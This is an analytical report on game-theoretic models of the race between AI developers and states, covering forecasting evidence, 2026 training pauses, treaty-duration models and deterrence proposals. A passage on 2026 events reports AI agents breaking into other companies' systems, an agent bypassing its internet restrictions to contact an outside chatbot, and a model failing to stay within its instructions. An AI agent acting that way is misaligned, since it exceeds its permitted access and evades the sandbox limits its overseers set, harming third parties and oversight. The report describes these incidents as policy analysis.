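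Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, builds the size of payoffs into the prediction. Players choose better options more often, but not always, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Unlike level-k players, they have correct beliefs about what others will do, including how often others slip. The usual version uses the logit formula, which *Quantal response equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Markov strategies* sets out. With two options, it is:

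Probability of pausing = e^(λU₁) / (e^(λU₁) + e^(λU₂))

Here U₁ is the expected payoff from pausing, U₂ is the expected payoff from racing, and λ is the player's precision. At a precision of 0, a player picks each option half the time. If one option is worth 1 more than the other, a player picks it 73 per cent of the time at a precision of 1 and 99 per cent of the time at a precision of 5.

Suppose each firm pauses with probability q. When p is 20 per cent, pausing is worth 1.8q − 0.8 more than racing, so a solution is any q that satisfies q = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(1.8q − 0.8))). When p is 12 per cent, the difference is 1.08q − 0.88. The following solutions are this report's own calculations, not experimental results.

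| Precision (λ) | Chance that each firm pauses, p = 20% | Chance that each firm pauses, p = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 39% |
| 3 | 93% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% or 2% | 1% |

At a precision of 5 and a p of 20 per cent, there are two stable solutions, much like the two equilibria of the ordinary stag hunt, and an unstable one at about 40 per cent. If each firm first expects its rival to pause with a probability above 40 per cent, and both keep adjusting to each other, they move towards 99 per cent, while if they start below 40 per cent, they move towards 2 per cent. Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014), in *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, sort solutions by stability and find that in certain games the stable ones predict behaviour better than the full set does.

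A little imprecision can therefore help. When p is 20 per cent and precision is 3, firms make mistakes often enough that neither can be confident its rival will race, so mutual racing is no longer a solution. It becomes a second solution only when precision exceeds about 3.1.

When p is 12 per cent, imprecision has the opposite effect. A firm needs to be 81 per cent sure that its rival will pause before pausing makes sense, and even rare mistakes undermine that confidence. A joint pause becomes a solution only when precision is above about 20. An analyst who checks only for Nash equilibria would call a joint pause possible at both levels of danger, but at 12 per cent it requires two firms that hardly ever make mistakes.

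Models of this kind have a good record of explaining laboratory data. Goeree and Holt (1999), in *Stochastic game theory*, argue that relaxing the assumptions of perfect rationality and foresight much better explains people's first decisions and how they learn. But these models add a parameter to estimate, the precision λ, which nobody has measured for the head of an AI company. Its value is meaningful only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because multiplying every payoff by five has the same effect as multiplying λ by five.

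### Experts, high stakes and organisations

A defender of the standard assumption can say that none of these people resemble the leaders of a government or a large company, who have experience, far more than £5 at stake, and staff to check their reasoning.

The best evidence on experience comes from politics. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens and asked whether the same change in a scenario affected the two groups differently. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of his 162 comparisons (11.7 per cent) showed a significant difference after he corrected for the number of tests. This result survived many of their own checks.

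Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) quotes an abstract in which Kertzer concludes that political scientists overstate how differently elites and the public make decisions. He attributes many differences in the two groups' political attitudes to elites' characteristics, such as their demographic background, rather than to their expertise.

Bram reached a similar view from five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public. The groups were about equally willing to entrench their own party's power. This willingness was strongest among committed ideologues, politicians in highly competitive districts, and people who saw their opponents as especially threatening. If AI executives are similar, fierce competition may affect what they are willing to do, as well as how carefully they think about it.

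These studies weaken the claim that leaders are a different kind of decision-maker, but they don't show that leaders reason badly. Leaders and ordinary people can respond to a scenario in the same way because both are right. The other 143 comparisons don't prove that the groups are the same, since samples of politicians are often small and can miss real differences. Few of the politicians had to predict a rival's calculations, the skill that equilibrium requires. Analysts of AI strategy can reasonably treat experiments on ordinary people as evidence about leaders, but these experiments aren't enough to predict what a particular leader will do.

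High stakes probably make people more careful. In the quantal response model, raising all the stakes fivefold at a fixed λ makes serious mistakes much rarer. But with p at 20 per cent, this moves the firms from the first row of the table to the third, where they may settle into racing 98 per cent of the time. Each firm would be choosing well given what the other does, so more care would not stop them racing.

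Organisations can correct some errors. A company can hire people trained in game theory, and if it asks several teams to check a forecast, it should catch a slip in arithmetic, though it is less likely to catch an assumption that all the teams share. Organisations also add errors, as the Soviet construction units in Cuba did. A defender of the standard assumption would need to show that the errors organisations correct outweigh the ones they add, which may be true of only some decisions.

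### Right reasoning about the wrong game

The repaired models handle two kinds of failure well. Level-k models represent people who reason only a few steps ahead, or who underestimate how far others reason. Quantal response models represent occasional slips and the tendency to ignore small advantages. A modeller can combine the two models. Representing people who become more reckless when they fall behind requires another addition, such as a payoff that depends on a player's position.

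None of this covers a player who has misunderstood the situation. Suppose the true probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent, but both firms believe it is 5 per cent. They think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and at a precision of 1 each races 62 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on what it expects the other to do. At a precision of 5, each races 92 to 99 per cent of the time. Higher precision makes this mistake more consistent, whereas in an ordinary quantal response model it makes mistakes rarer.

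Leaders could also know the danger and still misidentify the game they are in. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more. If they also consider ruin more than nine times as bad as winning is good, then by their own estimates they are in a stag hunt. A leader in that position who assumes the game is a prisoner's dilemma will dismiss a verified pause that would serve the company's own aims.

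A player may also overlook an option. Participants in the AI-race experiment chose between two buttons, so they had no other option to overlook. Real leaders have to come up with their own options, as Amodei did with pacing. A modeller can add an overlooked option or a mistaken belief to a game, but only after finding out about it, for instance from leaders' private remarks or from how people act in a war game.

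## How well the models predict

The models make different kinds of predictions, which require different tests. The prisoner's dilemma predicts a single outcome, in which all firms race, so one firm pausing would be enough to contradict it. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also predicts a direction of change, with the leading team taking fewer precautions as its advantage shrinks. A researcher could check this without knowing how careful the team was initially. Fudenberg and Koh derive conditions, such as a level of danger below which firms cannot sustain restraint. Testing such a condition requires measuring the danger as well as observing the firms.

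Predicting the direction of a change can require little information. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita describes a prediction about revolution in Egypt that required no deep knowledge of the country's history or culture. His theory implied that a revolt's chances of success and expected rewards were rising quickly in 2010, while its expected costs were not. (He also co-wrote *War and Reason*; the model of AGI firms dividing their budgets is by a different Bueno de Mesquita.)

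It is hard to tell when a model with several equilibria has failed. If two firms are in a stag hunt, the model is consistent with both racing or both pausing, and only a lasting outcome in which one races and the other pauses would count against it. Repeated games can have far more equilibrium outcomes, as the folk theorem shows.

The analyst also decides what the players are choosing. Organizations and Markets' *Is Game Theory in Trouble?* (2007) quotes an argument that, for any feasible outcome consistent with individual rationality, some set of strategies makes it an equilibrium. Suppose two firms sell an identical product that costs 3 to make, and the price is 12 minus the number of units they sell. If each firm chooses a price, they undercut each other until the price is 3. If each chooses a quantity, both make 3 units and the price is 6. An economist who sees either price can name a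 game that fits it, so the price can prove the model wrong only if the economist decided what the firms were choosing before looking at it.

### Game theorists against students

The most direct test of forecasting skill is a 2002 study by the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*. Green gave people descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to pick, from a list, the decision the parties had actually made. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and 290 other people made 207 using their unaided judgement. Another 933 people, mostly students, acted out the conflicts in groups, and each group's decision counted as one forecast, for a total of 158.

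The role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Picking at random would have scored 27 per cent.

The game theorists' lead over the unaided judges came almost entirely from one case, in which a drug company's directors had to decide what to do about a product. The game theorists predicted this decision correctly 84 per cent of the time, but the consumers on the other side of the conflict took no part in the case, so there was no interaction to predict. In the other five cases, the game theorists scored 28 per cent and the unaided judges 27. Scott Armstrong, whose earlier experiments supplied much of Green's data, concluded in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) that the advantage of game theory over unaided judgement might be illusory. He also thought the design favoured the game theorists, who could, for example, skip conflicts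 they found unsuitable, as nine of the 21 did.

Other commentators suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others, so Green looked for the kinds that researchers had already tried to forecast with it. The follow-up paper, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005), dropped the drug company conflict and added three conflicts of those kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts in the combined data.

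| Conflict | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in a steel plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
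| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones. Before hearing the results, 77 academics, students and practitioners tended to expect game theorists to do better, with median guesses of 50 per cent accuracy for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

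These experiments tested the judgment of game theorists more than the predictions of formal models. Green found no evidence that the participants, who reported spending about 40 minutes on each of the original conflicts, had built formal models. Five students with some training in game theory rated how much each written explanation of a forecast used the theory, and the average rating was 2.2 out of 10. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the rest, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

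Green's selection of people and conflicts is also open to criticism. He approached 558 people to get his first 21 forecasters. Some who declined said game theory did not suit the problems, and the economist Herbert Gintis told him that predicting individual conflicts was "not what game theory is good at". Green admits that eight conflicts is a small sample, and that by choosing cases with readily available information he may have missed those that suit formal analysis. He also compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, so the right answer was always among them, which nobody can guarantee for a forecaster of the AI race.

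A game theorist's quick opinion is unlikely to be much help in predicting how a negotiation will end. It is not yet known whether a carefully built model would do better. One benchmark for such a model to beat comes from Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, in which forecasters who reasoned systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time.

### A model with a track record

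Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has used an explicit model to forecast political decisions for decades. The blog post *Computer game theory models* describes his method. He chooses a specific question and interviews four or five experts, who help him identify the 20 or 30 players who can influence the answer. The experts then score each player on what outcome it wants, how hard it will work for it, how much clout it has and how firm its resolve is. A computer uses the scores to simulate the bargaining.

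The method is loosely based on a voting theory in which the median position wins. A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows how heavily the forecast depends on the experts. Suppose three groups disagree about how many months of testing a government should require before a company releases a new AI model. Each group's weight is its clout multiplied by its effort.

| Group | Months it wants | Clout | Effort | Weight |
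|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Industry ministry | 2 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Security agency | 8 | 60 | 90% | 54 |

The groups that want 2 months or less have a combined weight of 60 out of 114, so the weighted median is 2 months. If the experts had scored the security agency's clout at 70 instead of 60, its weight would be 63 and the forecast would jump to 8 months. Such jumps may be rarer in the full model, which has more players and several rounds of bargaining. Its forecasts still depend on what the experts know.

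The best-known claim for the model, that it is right 90 per cent of the time, comes from Stanley Feder, a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analyst. He told Science News, in the article *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, that he had used the model well over a thousand times. In a profile on the Hoover Institution's website, he says the CIA tested it on scores of issues before the outcomes were known.

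*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) describes Feder's findings more fully. Both the model and the experts who supplied its numbers got the general direction of the outcome right about 90 per cent of the time. The model was exactly right in about 60 per cent of cases, and the experts half as often. When the two disagreed, the model was right. So the experts already knew roughly what would happen, and the model made their knowledge more precise.

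Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored thousands of expert predictions, doubted that Bueno de Mesquita's record was much of an achievement. A weather forecaster in Phoenix can be right 90 per cent of the time by always predicting a dry day. Tetlock also pointed out that averaging several experts' forecasts routinely beats the individual experts, so a model that combines their views might be doing no more than averaging. In *Reading tarot on K Street* (2009), he warned that if enough people make predictions, a few will build up impressive records by luck, and he called for independent scoring. He nevertheless described Bueno de Mesquita's performance as impressive.

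Bueno de Mesquita answered that the CIA's questions were not easy. They included who would replace Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the 1991 Soviet coup would succeed. But a simple rule might also have answered them well. Outsiders cannot calculate how well, because the agency has not disclosed when it made the forecasts. Feder was also one of the model's heaviest users, though he may still have judged it fairly.

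Bueno de Mesquita says that he and others have published hundreds of forecasts in peer-reviewed outlets before the outcomes were known. His model predicted European Union decisions better than its rivals in a 1994 comparison, but worse in a larger one in 2006. His revised model later beat those rivals on the 2006 data, but this is weaker evidence than the original comparisons because the outcomes were by then available to anyone designing a model.

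He also tested the revised model against the assumption that nothing would change. Using only data from 1980, he calculated how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. The model was less accurate than that assumption in the 1980s but more accurate afterward. Again, he ran the test when the results were known. No later data went into the model, but he chose how to measure its inputs knowing that the Cold War had ended.

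This record suggests that game theory can help organise expert knowledge about a policy decision when experts know who the players are and what they want. It gives less support to models of an AI race, where modellers usually assume the players' preferences and have no record of scored forecasts.

### Developers that held back in 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of the simplest model, the single-round prisoner's dilemma. If the leading developers are in one, none of them will hold back alone.

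In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A policy that depends on the lead is closer to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that is further ahead can be more cautious. A firm in a stag hunt might also adopt such a policy if it didn't trust its rivals to pause. The change also looks like what the prisoner's dilemma predicts, except that a firm in that game would race however large its lead.

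OpenAI's behaviour is harder to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma. After its agents broke into other companies' systems in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), adds that its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

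On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped all other training in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its instructions.

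Without waiting for OpenAI, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. On one reading, OpenAI, a leading developer, held back while others went ahead, which a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would never do.

On the other reading, OpenAI was pursuing its own interest after the incidents had changed its payoffs. A company whose agents attack other businesses may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. In the running example, with the catastrophe probability at 5 per cent, if firm B races, firm A's payoff is −0.45 from racing and −1.40 from pausing. If an incident lowers A's payoff from racing by more than 0.95 and leaves B's unchanged, A should pause even though B races. If the reduction is between 0.5 and 0.95, A should pause only if B does.

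In this example, racing is the best reply to a racing rival however likely a catastrophe is, so fear of a shared catastrophe would not lead one firm to pause alone. If a firm does pause alone, the example is missing something, such as a loss that falls on one firm, a belief that a second racer adds to the danger, or leaders who would refuse to cause a disaster even if a rival might cause it anyway.

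The second reading seems more likely for the August and September pauses, since they followed OpenAI's own incidents and OpenAI tied the end of the September pause to better safeguards. The August pause was also short, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A company can stop briefly to fix a safety problem and still be racing. But anyone who defends the prisoner's dilemma this way should say in advance how long a pause would have to last to count against the model, because otherwise "racing" could describe anything a company does.

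Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks fits the second reading less well, because it accompanied Amodei's argument for slowing the whole industry and was not just a fix after one incident. Still, a visible sacrifice could have helped Anthropic win support for laws that would also bind its rivals.

The pauses are also relevant to Tan's claim that a warning shot would not slow a race unless governments changed the payoffs. OpenAI slowed down in August, before any new law or penalty. That fits better with Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, in which firms stop sooner when they learn that the hazard is greater. But one brief pause cannot decide between the models. A break-in at a few companies is a much smaller warning than the disaster Tan had in mind, and the prospect of an investigation may have changed the payoffs before any government acted.

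### Valuable technologies that people slowed down

The record is longer for other technologies. Grace lists cases in which she thinks concern about safety or ethics greatly slowed research or adoption, despite substantial economic value. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and later agreed guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

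These cases are good evidence against the idea that people always build whatever is profitable. But many do not test the prisoner's dilemma, because a regulator could punish anyone who went ahead. For example, the drug companies that obeyed the ban on strep A trials were not relying on each other's restraint.

Cloning and the genetic modification of humans are closer to the AI case, since no world government enforces a ban. Grace says that countries have barely pursued these technologies, even though the technologies might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement 

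prevents it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. But if most governments find these practices repugnant, they are not tempted to defect, and their restraint shows only that they were never in a prisoner's dilemma.

The main objection to Grace's argument is that none of these technologies offered military or commercial benefits comparable to those of advanced AI. A country that cloned humans would wait decades for any benefit, whereas an AI company can sell a new model within weeks. Nuclear weapons did offer a great military advantage, and their history supports both sides. Ten states built them, although South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Other states that could have built them chose not to, some of them under a nuclear ally's protection. Biological weapons are a less encouraging case, because the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that banned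 them and secretly expanded its programme.

Grace acknowledges some of this uncertainty. She calls the economic value of her examples a guess, and wonders whether biological and chemical weapons might not be useful. Her list makes it unreasonable to assume that restraint over AI is impossible, but it can't show how likely restraint is, because it includes only technologies that people slowed down. Estimating that would require a list of all technologies that offered large gains and seemed dangerous, including those that nobody slowed.

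### Data that would separate the explanations

The possible explanations for why companies announce pauses imply different responses by a company to particular events. More announcements would not settle why companies make them.

| Why a company might race or hold back | After a rival verifiably pauses | After its own incident | After a rival's incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing pays whatever rivals do | Keeps racing | Keeps racing | Keeps racing |
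| Pausing pays if rivals pause | Slows down | Slows only if rivals do | Slows only if rivals do |
| Incidents are costly to the company responsible | Keeps racing | Slows until it has fixed the fault | Keeps racing, unless it has the same fault |
| Leaders refuse to add to the danger | Depends on the remaining danger | Slows down | Slows if the incident reveals a shared danger |

Comparing a company's safety work before and after a rival's release would be an especially informative test of the race models, which predict that a company will cut testing when a release narrows its lead. If testing stays the same, either the company is showing restraint or its safety work does not slow it down. Total spending is a poor measure because a growing company can spend more on safety every year while testing each model less. Better measures include the number of days between the end of training and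 release, the share of computing power used for safety research, and the number of known problems unresolved on the release date.

Companies often hear about a rival's release in advance and may hurry or delay their own in response, which complicates the comparison. Researchers would learn most from releases that surprised competitors, and from comparing the testing of models that were at a similar stage when the news broke.

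There may also be too few releases to detect a modest effect. Suppose testing lasts 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-day cut at the usual significance level, a study would need about 63 releases before such surprises and 63 after. Detecting a 15-day cut would take only about seven of each. A few laboratories might therefore supply enough data to detect the larger effect of competition but not the smaller one.

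The companies already hold most of these records, and embedded evaluators could collect them in a common form. Modellers could then publish forecasts before a release and score them against the assumption that the company will do what it did last time. The comparison would have to cover ordinary months as well as dramatic ones, because someone who predicts every month that no laboratory will pause will usually be right but will miss every pause.

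## How a model's result becomes policy advice

Governments often have to act before anyone can check a model's forecasts. In nuclear strategy, the extreme case, officials had to decide which weapons to build and which threats to make when no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. Some of their advisers used game theory, and people who now apply game theory to AI often treat that history as a precedent.

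### The nuclear precedent

RAND's early game theorists mostly studied pure conflict, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, such as a duel between a fighter and a bomber. Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND in the late 1950s, was more interested in enemies who share an interest, such as avoiding nuclear war. He argued that a player can gain by giving up options. The American garrison in West Berlin was far too small to stop the Soviet army, but any attack would have killed American soldiers. A president would then have found it hard to stay out of the war, so the threat to defend the city was easier to believe.

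Schelling also explained how two countries that both want peace could go to war because each fears a surprise attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country loses 40 if it strikes first, 100 if its enemy does, and nothing if neither strikes. It should strike if it puts the chance of an enemy attack above 40 per cent. If the enemy then moves its missiles to submarines, where they would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate, the country might lose 90 by striking first. It should now wait unless it puts the chance of an attack above 90 per cent. So a country can be safer when its enemy's missiles are hard to destroy, which few people would have guessed without working through the game.

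Historians disagree about how much such reasoning affected policy. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) presents RAND's analysts as the people who taught Washington how to think about nuclear war. Bruce Kuklick's *Blind Oracles* (2006) argues that such experts mostly gave politicians reasons for what they had already decided to do. The timing gives Kuklick some support, because the US Navy began its Polaris submarine missile programme in 1956, before Schelling published his analysis. RAND's famous study of vulnerable bomber bases, led by Albert Wohlstetter, relied on detailed comparisons of costs and distances and used little game theory.

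Even a sound theory can be hard to apply. Kaplan recounts that in 1964 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, asked Schelling how the United States could use bombing to influence North Vietnam. By Schelling's reasoning, the bombing had to come with a demand that North Vietnam could meet and the Americans could check. The two men talked for more than an hour and could not think of one. The bombing campaign began the next year anyway.

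Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who made important contributions to game theory, objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that the formalism narrowed the questions strategists asked. Once analysts have written down the payoffs, they ask how to do best against the opponent. They no longer discuss whether the conflict is real, whether the aims are worth pursuing, or what it means to put a number on millions of deaths. Rapoport's objection was more to how people used the theory than to the theory itself, and he went on using the prisoner's dilemma to study how cooperation develops. But when a government commissions a study of how to win a race, the analysts are unlikely to examine whether it should compete at all.

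### From theorem to recommendation

In the running example, a joint pause is an equilibrium if the probability of catastrophe is above 10 per cent. To conclude from this that Washington should seek a pause treaty with Beijing, an adviser also has to judge what would count as a pause, and whether the estimate of the danger and the stakes behind the 10 per cent threshold are reasonable. The adviser also has to judge whether anything missing from the model, such as a third country, would reverse the result, and whether a treaty would do more good than alternatives such as better security at the laboratories. A mistake in any of these judgements can make the advice wrong even though the theorem is right.

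### A treaty with an expiry date

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), examines how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. In the main example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and this helps less as the gap closes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that began later would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months after two.

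Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which inspectors may discover cheating. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country, a joint race 1, and successful cheating 3.2 to the cheater. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the race resumes and the cheater gets 1. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 when it works and loses 1.5 when it fails, so inspectors must catch it at least 32 per cent of the time to deter it. As the follower's catch-up time falls, catching cheaters that often takes more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing rather than racing.

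Gan suggests that negotiators could set detection deadlines that become stricter over time, schedule an earlier restart, or require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verify that they do. In the example, matched safety research extends the agreement to month 25.5.

The paper is unusually open about its numbers. The speed of AI progress and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained takeoff are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the cost of monitoring, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. In a note, Gan adds that the final date is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The table shows what happens when one input changes. The last row is calculated from the paper's formulas.

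| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months, not six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
| Strategic control is worth twice as much | About 11 |

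An official who remembers only "19 months" therefore remembers the least reliable part of the paper. Its general point, that growing computing power shortens the time available to respond, is much more reliable.

Gan also replaced the chosen risks with those from the simulated scenario, in which a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The agreement is then possible only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible.

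The 18.9-month limit also depends on the game's definition of successful cheating, which is that the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Gan acknowledges that the game applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. The limit would not apply to a government that cares only about who finishes first, because the follower's cheating would not be decisive.

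### When a second model changes the advice

Gan's other paper from November 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, leaves out foreign rivals. Its common rule for slowing the takeoff would cut the three companies' research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. But in *Agreements Have a Clock*, companies that followed this rule would lose their lead to a foreign rival after about 13.6 months. The smallest constant research share that would keep them ahead is 0.85 per cent, which would put the global chance of catastrophe at 72 per cent.

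Advice about openness also depends on whether there is a foreign rival. Among domestic companies alone, publishing every finding immediately would slow the race to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. With a foreign rival, publication also helps the follower. In Gan's model, halving the flow of knowledge to the follower would let the leader pause for about three months longer and would lower the global chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would lower it only to 24 per cent. These results are not enough to choose a policy, because Gan does not model what the measures would cost or whether they are feasible.

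The model with a foreign rival has its own fragile assumption, which is that the danger in both countries ends when one of them reaches the final milestone. Under that assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it too reaches the milestone, the same pause leaves a 79 per cent chance.

Gan also uses the model of domestic companies to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much by going faster as it did before. That seems right, though reaching this conclusion hardly requires a calibrated model.

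However, an agreement could make the race safer without slowing it. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the companies would race harder. With a common rule on research as well, the chance would be about 4 per cent. The model cannot show whether the accord's audits would increase safety research by anything like that much, because that depends on the auditors and the companies, and the model contains no information about either.

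The harder race is also a reason to be cautious about the model. The companies would put 75 per cent of their computing power into research and 25 per cent into safety, leaving nothing for customers, because their payoffs don't include revenue from customers. Gan also set the strength of competition so that companies would devote half their computing power to research, as the scenario assumed. The model's estimate of how much competition contributes to the race therefore partly reflects that target, as the paper says.

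### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a policy modelled directly on nuclear deterrence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. They might corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb a data centre. If the threat worked, no state would make such a bid and no attack would be necessary. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presented the idea to a general audience and urged the United States to expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival projects.

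The proposal depends on three probabilities: that the rival notices the bid in time, that it dares to attack, and that the attack works. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the racing state and a sabotaged attempt is worth −1. The threat then deters the state only if the product of the three probabilities exceeds 50 per cent. If the rival would notice 80 per cent of the time, always attack, and succeed 60 per cent of the time, the product is 48 per cent and the state should race. If the rival would attack only half the time, the product falls to 24 per cent. Even that threat could deter a state for which failure was four times as bad as success was good, because the threshold would then be 20 per cent.

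Critics doubt all three probabilities. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states would find it hard to observe how close a rival was to superintelligence, so they could miss a real threat or attack a project that posed none. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr reviewed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr later wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. His claim may be too strong if the threat is a single cyberattack on a training run, but a delay of a few weeks would hardly deter a state that expected to gain global dominance.

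Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the proposal as three claims that lead to two conclusions. This helps because the original argument moves quickly from what great powers will fear to what they will do. A state may be terrified of a rival's project and still not attack it if it fears retaliation more.

Root's games, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, do not straightforwardly support MAIM, because sabotage has a different role in the two arguments. For Hendrycks and colleagues it is a threat that keeps the peace if nobody has to carry it out, while in Root's first game both countries carry it out. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, all of which make the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, since repetition can sustain cooperation in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Anyone using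 that result for advice should find out which assumption is responsible. When Root includes the cumulative risks of misuse and loss of control, cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible, which is the result most useful to a diplomat and one that a summary of the first game alone would miss.

### From a paper to a commentary

In December 2025, David Tan posted a paper that models the "suicide region", in which a player deploys AI at an expected loss so that its rival cannot deploy first. The model reached policy readers the next month, when the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *The Nuclear Fallacy*, a commentary in which Tan argues that deterrence cannot stop the AI race.

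According to the commentary, states will race even if the probability of catastrophe is high, and "the rational move is to ignore the risk". The result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is narrower, because only the size of the catastrophe cancels out, not its probability. With the numbers used earlier, going first is better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is above 1.25. If the chance that the system is safe is 10 per cent instead of 80, the prize must be above 10. Control of the world might well be worth more than either figure, in which case the conclusion comes mainly from the assumed size of the prize.

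The commentary also states as fact that Washington and Beijing are trapped in the suicide region. The paper's graph places the current race in that region, but the paper has no estimates of the prize, the danger or the cost to justify placing it there. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, and it leaves the value of waiting to future research.

The contrast with nuclear weapons in the commentary's title depends on what each player expects the other to do. By the paper's formula, a nuclear first strike that costs 1, has an 80 per cent chance of success and otherwise brings a loss of 100 is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than 26.25. For AI the threshold is 1.25. The thresholds differ because attacking is compared with peace, while deploying AI is compared with letting the rival deploy it. If the rival will wait, the AI threshold is also 26.25.

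Tan argues that the two cases differ because a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while the loser of an AI race would be helpless. The specialists Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy disagree. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez, they argue that a country with a secure nuclear arsenal could still resist a rival with a huge lead in AI. They point out that North Korea resists coercion despite an enormous economic disadvantage. If they are right, winning the AI race is worth much less than the commentary assumes.

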